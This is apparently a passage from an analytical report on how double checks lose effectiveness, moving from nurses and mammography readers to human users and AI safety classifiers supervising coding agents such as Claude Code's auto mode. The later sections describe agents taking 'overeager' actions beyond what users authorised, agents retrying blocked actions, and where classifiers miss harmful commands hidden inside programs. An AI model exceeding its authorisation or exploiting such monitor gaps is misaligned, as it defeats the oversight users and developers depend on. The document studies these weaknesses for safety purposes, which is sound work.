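A test without the machine can help separate lost skill from lost attention. If people know there is no other checker and soon detect as many faults as comparable people who always checked alone, they had only stopped paying attention. If they try hard and still detect fewer, they have lost skill or never acquired it. In the robot experiment, this test would have required one more block of boards with Panda switched off.

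## Double checks in hospitals and other workplaces

The collective effort model predicts less loafing when people care about the outcome. Nurses and radiologists may therefore loaf less than students supervising an imaginary chemical plant, because their mistakes can harm a patient, while the students lose nothing by missing a fault. Most hospital studies do not show whether the laboratory effect also occurs there, because they count the errors that got through and do not record how hard anyone looked.

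### What a second nurse adds

Kruse and colleagues (1992) ran an early comparison of single and double checking on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Over 46 weeks, two wards switched between the two methods, in opposite orders, and the third always double-checked. Among 129,234 doses, the recorded error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse thus prevented 29% of recorded errors, or about one per 1,160 doses. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered to patients.

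A second nurse who caught 70% of the remaining errors would have prevented far more than 29%. Loafing could account for the shortfall, but so could mistakes that both nurses shared or that one nurse made after the check. The error count also came from charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. Error rates fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew that someone was counting errors.

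Koyama and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated only three as good quality. One, an observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. Another, a simulation, found no significant difference, and the third reported only how often nurses carried out the check. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

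One of the weaker studies, a trial of insulin injections, measured errors differently in its two groups. Nurses reported their own errors anonymously on the double-checking wards, while researchers searched the medical records on the others. Double checking appeared to reduce the odds of an error by 28%, but nurses may have reported fewer errors than researchers would have found in the records. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for individual nurses giving many injections each.

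Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that double checking reduces errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*. It agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of double checks. The two positions are compatible, since a shortage of good studies is not evidence that double checks fail.

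A more recent result in favour of double checking has a different weakness, because it relies on nurses' own records of both the checks and the doses. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, examined 452 prescriptions at a Brazilian hospital. Nurses had left out doses in 11 of the 260 prescriptions they had double-checked (4%) and in 27 of the 192 they had not (14%). The paper calls this a 30% reduction, but the ratio of the two rates is 0.30, which means a 70% reduction. A nurse who keeps careful records will both stamp the double check and tick off each dose, so the two could go together even if the check prevented nothing.

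### Skipped checks and checks that only confirm

A second check can fail because people don't do it properly or because the checker does it without much care. Only the lack of care is loafing as laboratory studies define it, but both problems produce the same disappointing error rate.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules. In one, observers watched nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double check, the ward's version of a blinded check, for 3,563 of those doses.

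| What the observers saw, where policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check (one nurse told the other what to expect) | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they double-checked and 71 when they did not. The rate is much higher than in the geriatric unit because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check (95% interval: 35% lower to 21% higher). The interval is wide partly because so few doses went without a check.

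We can learn almost nothing about independent checking from these figures, because it hardly ever happened. We also can't tell from them whether the second nurse was lazy. A nurse who hears "five milligrams of morphine" before looking at the syringe may look carefully and still see what she expects. This kind of priming raises what Swain and Guttmann's handbook calls the dependence between the two checks, even when the second nurse makes a full effort.

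The same observers found a benefit when the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check. Nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses. Nearly all of these checks were also primed. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they had a specific doubt, which gave the second nurse something to look for. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in general.

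Nurses give mostly practical reasons for skipping a check. According to Zhao and colleagues, these include interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. In a neonatal unit in Malaysia, the share of dose calculations that nurses counter-checked fell from 79% to 5% after managers introduced retraining and a standard procedure. The main reason for the fall was that a second nurse was hard to find.

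Other reasons resemble a self-interested checker's calculation. Nurses said they skipped the check more often when they knew the drug well or thought the risk was low, and double-checked more often when they had little confidence in their colleagues. Conte and Jacobs found the same pattern with transcripts. However, the nurses' accounts came from interviews and focus groups, and nobody had measured how reliable their colleagues were.

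Observers in a British children's hospital found that nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time but independently recalculated the dose in only 30% of cases, a difference that an average adherence rate would hide. Recalculating a dose takes more work than confirming the name on a vial, which a nurse can do at a glance.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* is unusual in recording both failures together. Researchers recorded each step as teams treated a simulated child in an emergency. They found 29 errors that nurses had made before the double check and could still have corrected, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong but did not notice the error. In the other 15 the check evidently omitted that step. If the researchers left out errors that nurses corrected in time, these figures do not give a detection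 rate. They do suggest that having nurses check every step would have caught only about half of these errors.

### Planted errors

In simulations, unlike in ward studies, researchers know which errors exist and can assign nurses to each kind of check. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a drug to a simulated patient. One group gave insulin, for which hospital policy required a double check, and the other gave midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse needed to check. Both groups faced a wrong-dose error and a wrong-drug error.

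Seven of 21 double-checking pairs (33%) noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of 22 nurses checking alone (9%). For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. If two nurses checked independently at the single-nurse rates, they should catch about 17% of dose errors and 79% of wrong drugs. The pairs did better than both figures, whereas loafing would have made them do worse.

The policy varied only with the drug, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Nurses may handle insulin more warily than midazolam under any policy. There were also so few pairs that the result for the dose error is compatible with no effect. Some second nurses made things worse by falsely reassuring a colleague who had voiced a concern, or by hurrying her.

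*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, reports the most direct test of loafing among nurses. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The 1,160 doses included 640 opportunities to catch a planted error.

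| Errors detected | Single check | Independent double check | Two independent nurses at the single-check rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second nurse added about half the gain expected if both nurses had worked independently and at full effort, much as in the 2016 Berlin experiment. That figure alone does not prove loafing, because two nurses at full effort whose errors had THERP's "high" level of dependence would catch 77.5%, almost exactly what these nurses caught.

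The trial therefore also compared how well each nurse detected errors when checking alone and when checking first in a pair, knowing that somebody else would check too. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. If they caught 73% alone, they caught roughly 58% as first checkers, a loss of about a fifth, which is close to the 25% in Cymek's 2018 study.

Loafing by the first nurse cannot explain the whole result, however. Two independent checkers who each caught 58% of the errors would together catch 82%, compared with the 67% observed. On these rough figures, the second nurse caught only about a fifth of the errors the first one missed. She may have made less effort too, or both nurses may have found the same errors hard to spot. A junior nurse may also have given way when a colleague disagreed with her.

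The experienced pairs achieved about five sixths of the possible gain. The gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the trial does not establish the cause. Junior nurses may have trusted a colleague to catch their mistakes, as the collective effort model would predict if they thought the colleague was better. Working beside someone else may also have distracted them. In Cymek's letter searches, by contrast, first inspectors worked at least as hard as people working alone, although Cymek's participants had only one task and never met their partners.

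*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article in Hospital + Healthcare by members of the research team, describes social loafing as a subconscious reduction of effort. The trial measured errors caught but did not record how long each nurse spent on each step or which steps she skipped. Double checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, but two people can take longer over a procedure even if each tries less.

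### Outside hospitals

Evidence from other workplaces comes largely from laboratories. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative studies in high-consequence industries other than healthcare and found nine. Two concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect more errors than one in any of the nine studies.

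The descriptions closely match the simulated cockpits and control rooms discussed earlier, so the review probably repeats much of that evidence rather than adding nine separate findings from airlines and factories. Most of the studies were of only fair quality, and small experiments, like the 2016 control-room one, often miss a real gain. Pairs did outperform individuals in Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments.

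### Reading mammograms twice

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of routine results for 805,206 women at 33 English screening centres. Two readers examined every woman's X-rays, and a further review, called arbitration, settled disagreements.

The centres detected 7,055 cancers. Only the second reader flagged 627 of them, about 9%, or 0.8 per thousand women screened. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of women for more tests. Recalling every woman whom either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.08%. By subtraction, about 25,800 women without cancer came back for tests, compared with about 31,900 if the first reader had decided alone. False alarms from two checkers therefore need not accumulate if someone resolves the disagreements.

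The 9% is an unreliable measure of how much a second reader adds, because loafing would raise it. Suppose two independent readers each find 70% of cancers. Of every 100 cancers, the pair finds 91, with 21 of them (23%) found only by the second reader. If loafing lowers both readers' rates to 60%, the pair finds 84, with 24 of them (29%) found only by the second reader. The second reader then appears more valuable even though the pair finds fewer cancers. Measuring loafing would require knowing how many cancers the first reader finds when no second reading will follow, and these centres always read twice.

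The low share shows that the two readings were far from independent. Two independent, equally good readers would produce a share of 9% only if each found about 90% of cancers, and together they would then miss about one in a hundred. Real programmes miss many more because some tumours are invisible or barely visible on the X-ray, and a second reader cannot find them by trying harder.

Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blinded and nonblinded second reading in the Dutch screening programme, alternating the method monthly over 87,487 screening examinations. Of all cancers found at screening or before the next screening, the programme detected 83% with blinded reading and 76% with nonblinded reading. Blinded reading also led to more recalls.

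Second readers who saw that a colleague had found nothing may have searched less carefully, or they may have searched just as carefully but been reluctant to contradict the colleague over a doubtful spot. The extra recalls under blinding fit the second explanation, since blinded readers don't know whether they are contradicting anyone. In Cymek's laboratory experiments, blinded and nonblinded pairs did about equally well.

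### AI in place of a second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and on the higher-scoring examinations they also saw marks where the software suspected cancer.

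| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

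The last two rows come from the results published in January 2026. They matter because some of the extra cancers found at screening could be harmless, whereas cancers that surface between screenings are ones the programme failed to find in time. The trial established that AI-supported reading was no worse by this measure, within a margin set beforehand, but the apparent 12% reduction in these cancers could be chance.

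The trial gives hospitals good reason to think that the combination of software and radiologist works, but it cannot show whether radiologists tried less. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software marks 70% of cancers and the radiologist accepts every correct mark. If she finds half of the remaining cancers herself, the pair catches 85%. If she finds only a third, the pair catches 80%. A large drop in her own searching therefore lowers the pair's detection rate by five percentage points. The trial could not detect such a drop because it measured detection only for the pair. It measured workload as the number of readings, which fell by 44%, without distinguishing hurried readings from careful ones.

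The control group also had two checkers, which makes the result harder to interpret. If loafing between colleagues weakens standard double reading, AI support could look better partly because fewer radiologists had a human partner to rely on. The design cannot separate that from a real contribution by the software. To isolate the radiologist's effort, a trial would need to run the software but hide its scores for some examinations, and record how long and where each radiologist looked. Examinations with low scores also contain very few cancers, so radiologists could miss a larger share of them through the low-prevalence effect alone.

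### What nurses say about sharing responsibility

Effort is hard to measure at work. Errors are rare or disputed, people are more careful when an observer is at the bedside, and nothing records whether a nurse who looked at a label read it. The Sydney observers timed the second nurse at 6.4 minutes per check, but a check can take that long with very little thought. Researchers have therefore often asked nurses directly about their effort.

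Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed the oncology nurses of three Swiss hospitals, and 274 of 389 replied. Of those who replied, 92% thought double checks were worth the resources, and 95% found it reassuring that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. Yet 49% agreed that a double check shares responsibility, and 28% said it was often a superficial routine in everyday practice.

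Of the nurses asked, 30% said that some colleagues relied too much on the second person, and 15% admitted that they sometimes did so themselves. Both figures could be accurate, because many nurses may have had the same few colleagues in mind. But people tend to judge themselves kindly, and 96% of these nurses were certain that they did the check correctly.

Such answers can show that nurses recognise the temptation to lean on a colleague, and they are good evidence about practical obstacles, which nurses see every day. They cannot show how much care is lost, because people may slacken without noticing, as participants in the Berlin control room seem to have done. People who feel that responsibility is shared also do not always check less. In the same Swiss survey, 66% said they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because they took the requirement as a sign that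 the drug was dangerous.

Schwappach and colleagues also describe a hospital that abandoned double checking. Its nurses had strongly opposed the change, but a year and a half later they welcomed single checks and said they felt more accountable for the medicines they gave. This fits the idea that people feel less responsible when someone else is also checking. It would be stronger evidence if someone had counted errors the same way before and after the change.

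## How a supervising user and an agent's safety filter share the checking

A person who supervises an AI agent often shares the checking with a safety filter. How much the two catch together depends on which one checks first and whether one can overrule the other.

### What can stop an agent's action

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To change anything on a computer, it writes a request, such as one to run a command that deletes a folder. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, call this surrounding software the harness. Every action passes through it, so developers put their checks there:

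- A permission prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no.
- A rule compares the action with fixed patterns and allows it, blocks it or forces a prompt.
- A sandbox limits what an action can reach once it runs, for example by cutting off the network.
- A model-based filter uses a second AI model to judge whether the action should run.

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that. If only 1% of actions were harmful, someone who refused every harmful action and nothing else would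 accept 99% of prompts.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a filter, and most new sessions now start in it. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because users can inspect and undo such edits later. A classifier, a second AI model, reviews nearly everything else, including commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This stops the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action and keeps hostile instructions on web pages from reaching the classifier.

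The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reassesses it with step-by-step reasoning, and the filter blocks the action only if the second stage flags it too.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
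| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because both stages must object, the second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through.

In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The filter missed 17% of these, but the test included only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. The test therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the filter may do worse on those.

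In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. The limit matters because each new attempt is another chance for the filter to miss a harmful action. If the filter missed 17% of harmful attempts, with each miss independent of the others, an agent that tried the same harmful action three times would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

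### Three ways to divide the checking

In filter-first checking, the filter blocks some actions and the user decides on the rest. Claude Code's manual mode works this way for users who have written "deny" rules, which block actions in every mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user acts as a second inspector. In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 study, second inspectors sharply reduced their effort when they had other work to do, as people who use agents usually do.

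The comparison is inexact because those second inspectors saw all the items, including the ones their partner had marked, and could disagree with the marks. A user sees only what the filter has let through and may never learn what it blocked. The user therefore has little evidence of how good the filter is, so trust in it has to come from its reputation or from the absence of visible accidents.

In user-first checking, the user approves and the filter can still block. Claude Code users can approve a written plan and then let auto mode carry it out while the classifier reviews the individual actions. Similarly, a command the user has approved still can't reach what a sandbox closes off. The user is in the position of a first inspector, and in Cymek's experiments first inspectors kept up their effort, perhaps because a partner would see their marks. That motive is weaker when the second checker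 is a classifier.

The user approves a plan while the classifier judges individual actions, so they check different things. The classifier also treats what the user has said as evidence of consent, so a careless approval can make it more lenient. In the terms of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, this makes the two checks dependent. Anthropic has removed part of this dependence with "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

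The third arrangement is referral, in which the filter decides clear cases and refers uncertain ones to the user. Auto mode comes close to this, although it normally has the agent look for another route before asking the user. Referral has no counterpart in sequential inspection, because most actions get only one check, either by the filter or, if referred, by the user.

Suppose that, of 100 harmful actions, a filter blocks 60, allows 10 and refers 30 to a user, who catches 60% of those. The user misses 12, so 22 harmful actions get through. If the filter had blocked the 30 itself, only 10 would have got through. Referral keeps the filter from wrongly blocking harmless actions, but the user's mistakes let some harmful ones through. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model chose which of an assistant's actions to refer to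 users. It referred all seven that went beyond the task, and users approved them 46% of the time.

Referring more actions to the reviewer isn't always safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to 20%. Over 125 mostly difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the filter referred everything. The best setting referred 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting was below 100% because the simulation assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

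### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a user working alone catches 60% of the harmful ones, missing 40. The table adds filters of different strengths before the user's check.

| Share caught by the filter | Harmful actions that reach the user | Escape if the user still catches 60% | Escape if the user catches 30% | Escape if the user stops looking |
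|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| 30% | 70 | 28 | 49 | 70 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 28 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

With the 90% filter, a user who stops looking lets 10 harmful actions through instead of four, which is still far fewer than the 40 that escaped before the filter was added. With the 30% filter, a user who stops looking lets 70 through, and the organisation would have done better without the filter.

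Let *f* be the share of harmful actions the filter catches, *u* the share the user catches alone, and *v* the share the user catches of those that get past the filter. A share (1 − *f*)(1 − *v*) escapes both. The pair does worse than the user alone when

(1 − *f*)(1 − *v*) > 1 − *u*, which means *v* < (*u* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

For the 30% filter, the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If *f* is at least as large as *u*, the threshold is zero or negative, and the user's rate cannot fall below it. Adding a filter can therefore do net harm only if the filter catches less than the user would alone. Whatever the filter blocks stays blocked even if the user never looks, so the pair always catches at least as much as the filter.

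The filter's benefit would disappear if the user's detection rate fell from 60% to 43%, a loss of 29%. People lost about 22% in the circuit-board experiment and 25% in Cymek's 2018 study. A user who lost 25% would catch 45%, and about 38 or 39 harmful actions would escape, barely fewer than the 40 that would escape without the filter. A filter that caught only 10% would do net harm once the user's rate fell below about 56%, which a 25% loss would more than cause. The purely self-interested checker from the earlier derivation would reduce effort until the detection rate fell exactly to the threshold, so the filter would save effort but prevent no harm.

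A user's catch rate may fall to 43% even if they take as much care as ever. If the user would have caught all 30 actions the filter blocks, they catch only 30 of the remaining 70. The filter then adds nothing, and any loss of care makes the result worse than it was without the filter.

The rule assumes that the filter doesn't change what users let the agent do. Someone who trusts a filter may hand over more work, which Sagan called overcompensation. With the 90% filter and a user who has stopped checking, total harm would exceed its old level if the agent took more than four times as many equally risky actions. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is far short of four times as many, though the number of completed changes only roughly indicates the number of actions.

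### Strong against one harm, blind to another

A filter can beat the user on average and still be much weaker on one type of harm. Many filters judge only the text of a command, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Shall We Approve?* why that can fail. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but each project defines what "clean" does, so the same text can also delete the source code in a different project.

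Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on two sets of tasks. In the first, where carrying out an ordinary request carelessly would cause harm, 14.8% of runs ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. In the second, where the harm was inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The researchers used an OpenAI model as the classifier, and the runs without approval used a different harness, so these figures are only a rough guide to the product. Their own checker, Caper, runs each command in a copy that it can restore, then judges what changed. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, harm on the second set fell to 6.9%. The classifier had missed most of these cases because it had no information about what the programs did.

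*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests whose scope was deliberately unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. The classifier doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something, but it also missed 70% of the excessive actions it did review. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict the 17% figure.

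The next table applies the net-harm rule to two types of harm, using invented figures. The filter catches 95% of harms visible in the command and 10% of those hidden inside a program. The user alone catches 60% of each type.

| Type of harm | Harmful actions | Escape with the user alone | Escape with the filter, user still at 60% | Escape with the filter, user stops looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
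| Visible in the command | 80 | 32 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hidden inside a program | 20 | 8 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 8.8 | 22 |

The filter catches 78% of harms overall, more than the user does, so fewer escape in total even if the user stops checking. But the number of hidden harms that escape then rises from eight to 18, and in that case the filter does net harm if a hidden harm is more than 2.8 times as bad as a visible one. More hidden harms escape than before the filter was added even if the user's catch rate for them falls only from 60% to just below 56%.

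In practice a user might not catch 60% of hidden harms either, because a prompt shows the same command that the classifier reads. If the user alone catches 5% and the filter 10%, adding the filter can't reduce the share caught, but the two together catch less than 15%. Catching more would require a checker with different information, such as a person who reads the program or a system that observes what the program does.

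### Harm becomes rarer among the actions the user sees

In the worked example, 100 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. If the filter blocks 90 of these and no harmless actions, the user sees 9,910 actions, of which 10 are harmful, or one in 991. People miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so the user probably catches fewer than 60% of the harmful actions that remain.

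The user also catches far fewer harmful actions for the same effort when the filter is present, which could lead someone to stop reading. At ten seconds a prompt, reading everything takes about 28 hours with or without the filter. In that time, the user catches 60 harmful actions without the filter, or one for every 28 minutes of reading, and six with it, or one for every four and a half hours.

The filter also changes the mix of harms. In the example with two types, hidden harms make up 20 of the 100 harmful actions the agent proposes but 18 of the 22 that reach the user. A user who has learned to watch for obviously destructive commands would then be watching for the less common type.

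Referring only some actions to the user makes harm more common among the prompts the user sees. In Yan's study, seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, compared with seven of the 10 that the model referred to the user.

### The case for AI as an extra audit layer

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues that even a mediocre AI checker can make people safer. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The paper introducing that benchmark concluded that current models were unsafe to use in laboratories, partly because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as the only safeguard, when a researcher would normally be checking as well. People get tired, overlook things while concentrating on something else and grow used to small departures from the rules.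 An AI model doesn't get tired, so it may notice hazards that a person misses.

Radpour illustrates the argument with the formula for independent checkers. A person who detects 80% of hazards and an AI that detects 70% together detect 94%. If the AI detects only 60%, they detect 92%. A tired person who detects only 50% reaches 85% with the help of the 70% AI.

The argument depends on the person and the AI missing different hazards, and Radpour calls uncritical deference to the AI the most dangerous way for that assumption to fail. The calculation also assumes that the person still catches 80% of hazards when working with the AI, which the evidence on loafing and complacency gives reason to doubt. By the net-harm rule, the 80% person does worse with the 70% AI than alone if their own rate falls below 33%, and worse with the 60% AI if it falls below 50%. The tired person can't do worse with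 the AI than alone, because the AI is the stronger checker, so the case for an audit layer is strongest where people check badly.

Unlike a filter that can block, an adviser helps only if the person acts on its warnings. If the person acts on half of the correct warnings, the 94% falls to 87%. Radpour treats false alarms only as friction, but friction is one reason people stop acting on warnings. Anthropic accepted more misses in its second stage to reduce false alarms.

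One test allows a rough check of whether a person and an AI miss different things. Anthropic showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers, who refused 143 of them, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only six, or 5%, of those it missed, so the two checks were not independent. By Yang and Park's formula, the dependence is about 62%, above THERP's high level. This estimate rests on six cases, and if the testers saw only a few different commands, one or two that were hard to recognise as dangerous could explain it.

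Even with this much dependence, adding the classifier to the testers would raise detection from 14% to 90%, while adding the testers to the classifier would raise it by about half a percentage point.

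## How closely people check AI agents

The worked example of a user and a filter assumed that a user alone catches 60% of harmful actions, then calculated the effect of a lower rate. Researchers have begun, mostly in 2026, to measure how carefully people check agents' work in practice and how often they miss things. These studies provide much less evidence about loafing, because measuring it requires comparing people who have a second layer, such as a filter or automated tests, with people who do the same checking without one. Only one of the studies comes close to making that comparison.

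### Reviewers who approve more as they go along

Programming agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reads and then approves, comments on or sends back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests for public projects. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

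Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. They also pooled everyone's reviews and divided them into tenths by the reviewer's experience at the time. Between the first tenth and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The 6.7-point rise within reviewers is the more reliable figure, because the busiest reviewers may have written more than their share of the late reviews in the pooled data.

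Reviewers who had grown used to agents and stopped reading closely would produce this pattern. So would reviewers who had learned, correctly, that the code was usually good. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two:

- The pull requests did not get smaller over time, so the later ones were probably not simpler.
- Experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did.
- In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

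The rise in approval rates could also reflect better code. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. They still lean towards habituation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). This is weak support, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults would also comment less and approve more. Settling the question would require counting the faults in changes that experienced reviewers approved.

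The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues did not compare projects that had automated tests or a second reviewer with projects that had neither, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of a second check. If the trend partly reflects people taking less care, experience with the agent alone could explain that.

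### Confident reviewers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) removed the uncertainty about code quality by planting the faults themselves. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function, and the participant could read, edit or run it, or question the agent about it. Participants also had to run an automated check and get a pass before handing in the work.

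Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a defect that the automated check caught, with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a defect that the check missed. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. They gave 43 confidence ratings for code they handed in with a silent defect still in it, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when the defect remained and 4.30 when the participant had fixed it.

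Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automated check | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements made risky | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by another route |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so counting who checked would have made supervision look careful. The biggest drop was from the number of people who checked anything to the number who checked something relevant. Many people reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for.

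In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. A test with a cancelled charge was relevant but would not have exposed it.

In five cases the participant had produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant. Some students in Manzey's spacecraft simulation made a similar mistake when they opened the right readings but did not take them in. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether people had got a task right. They spent 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 on those they got wrong, though part of that gap may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

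A visible failure may have made people more alert for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose check had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The arrangement resembles a nonblinded sequential check, with the automated check as the first inspector and the programmer as the second. One participant said that once the test cases and the check had passed, they assumed the solution was correct, as someone relying on another layer of checking would. But every participant had the automated check in every task, and only its verdict varied. People might have missed as many defects, or more, without the check. The experiment would have isolated the effect of having the check if some participants had worked without it.

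### What developers say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Many of the answers describe a sensible allocation of effort. About three quarters check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and nearly two thirds look harder at unexpected requests. This matches the calculation for the self-interested checker, who should put in more effort when a miss would be more serious.

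Interviewees also gave less sensible reasons. One said they read nothing when a delivery was due in three hours, and another said there were too many requests to go through.

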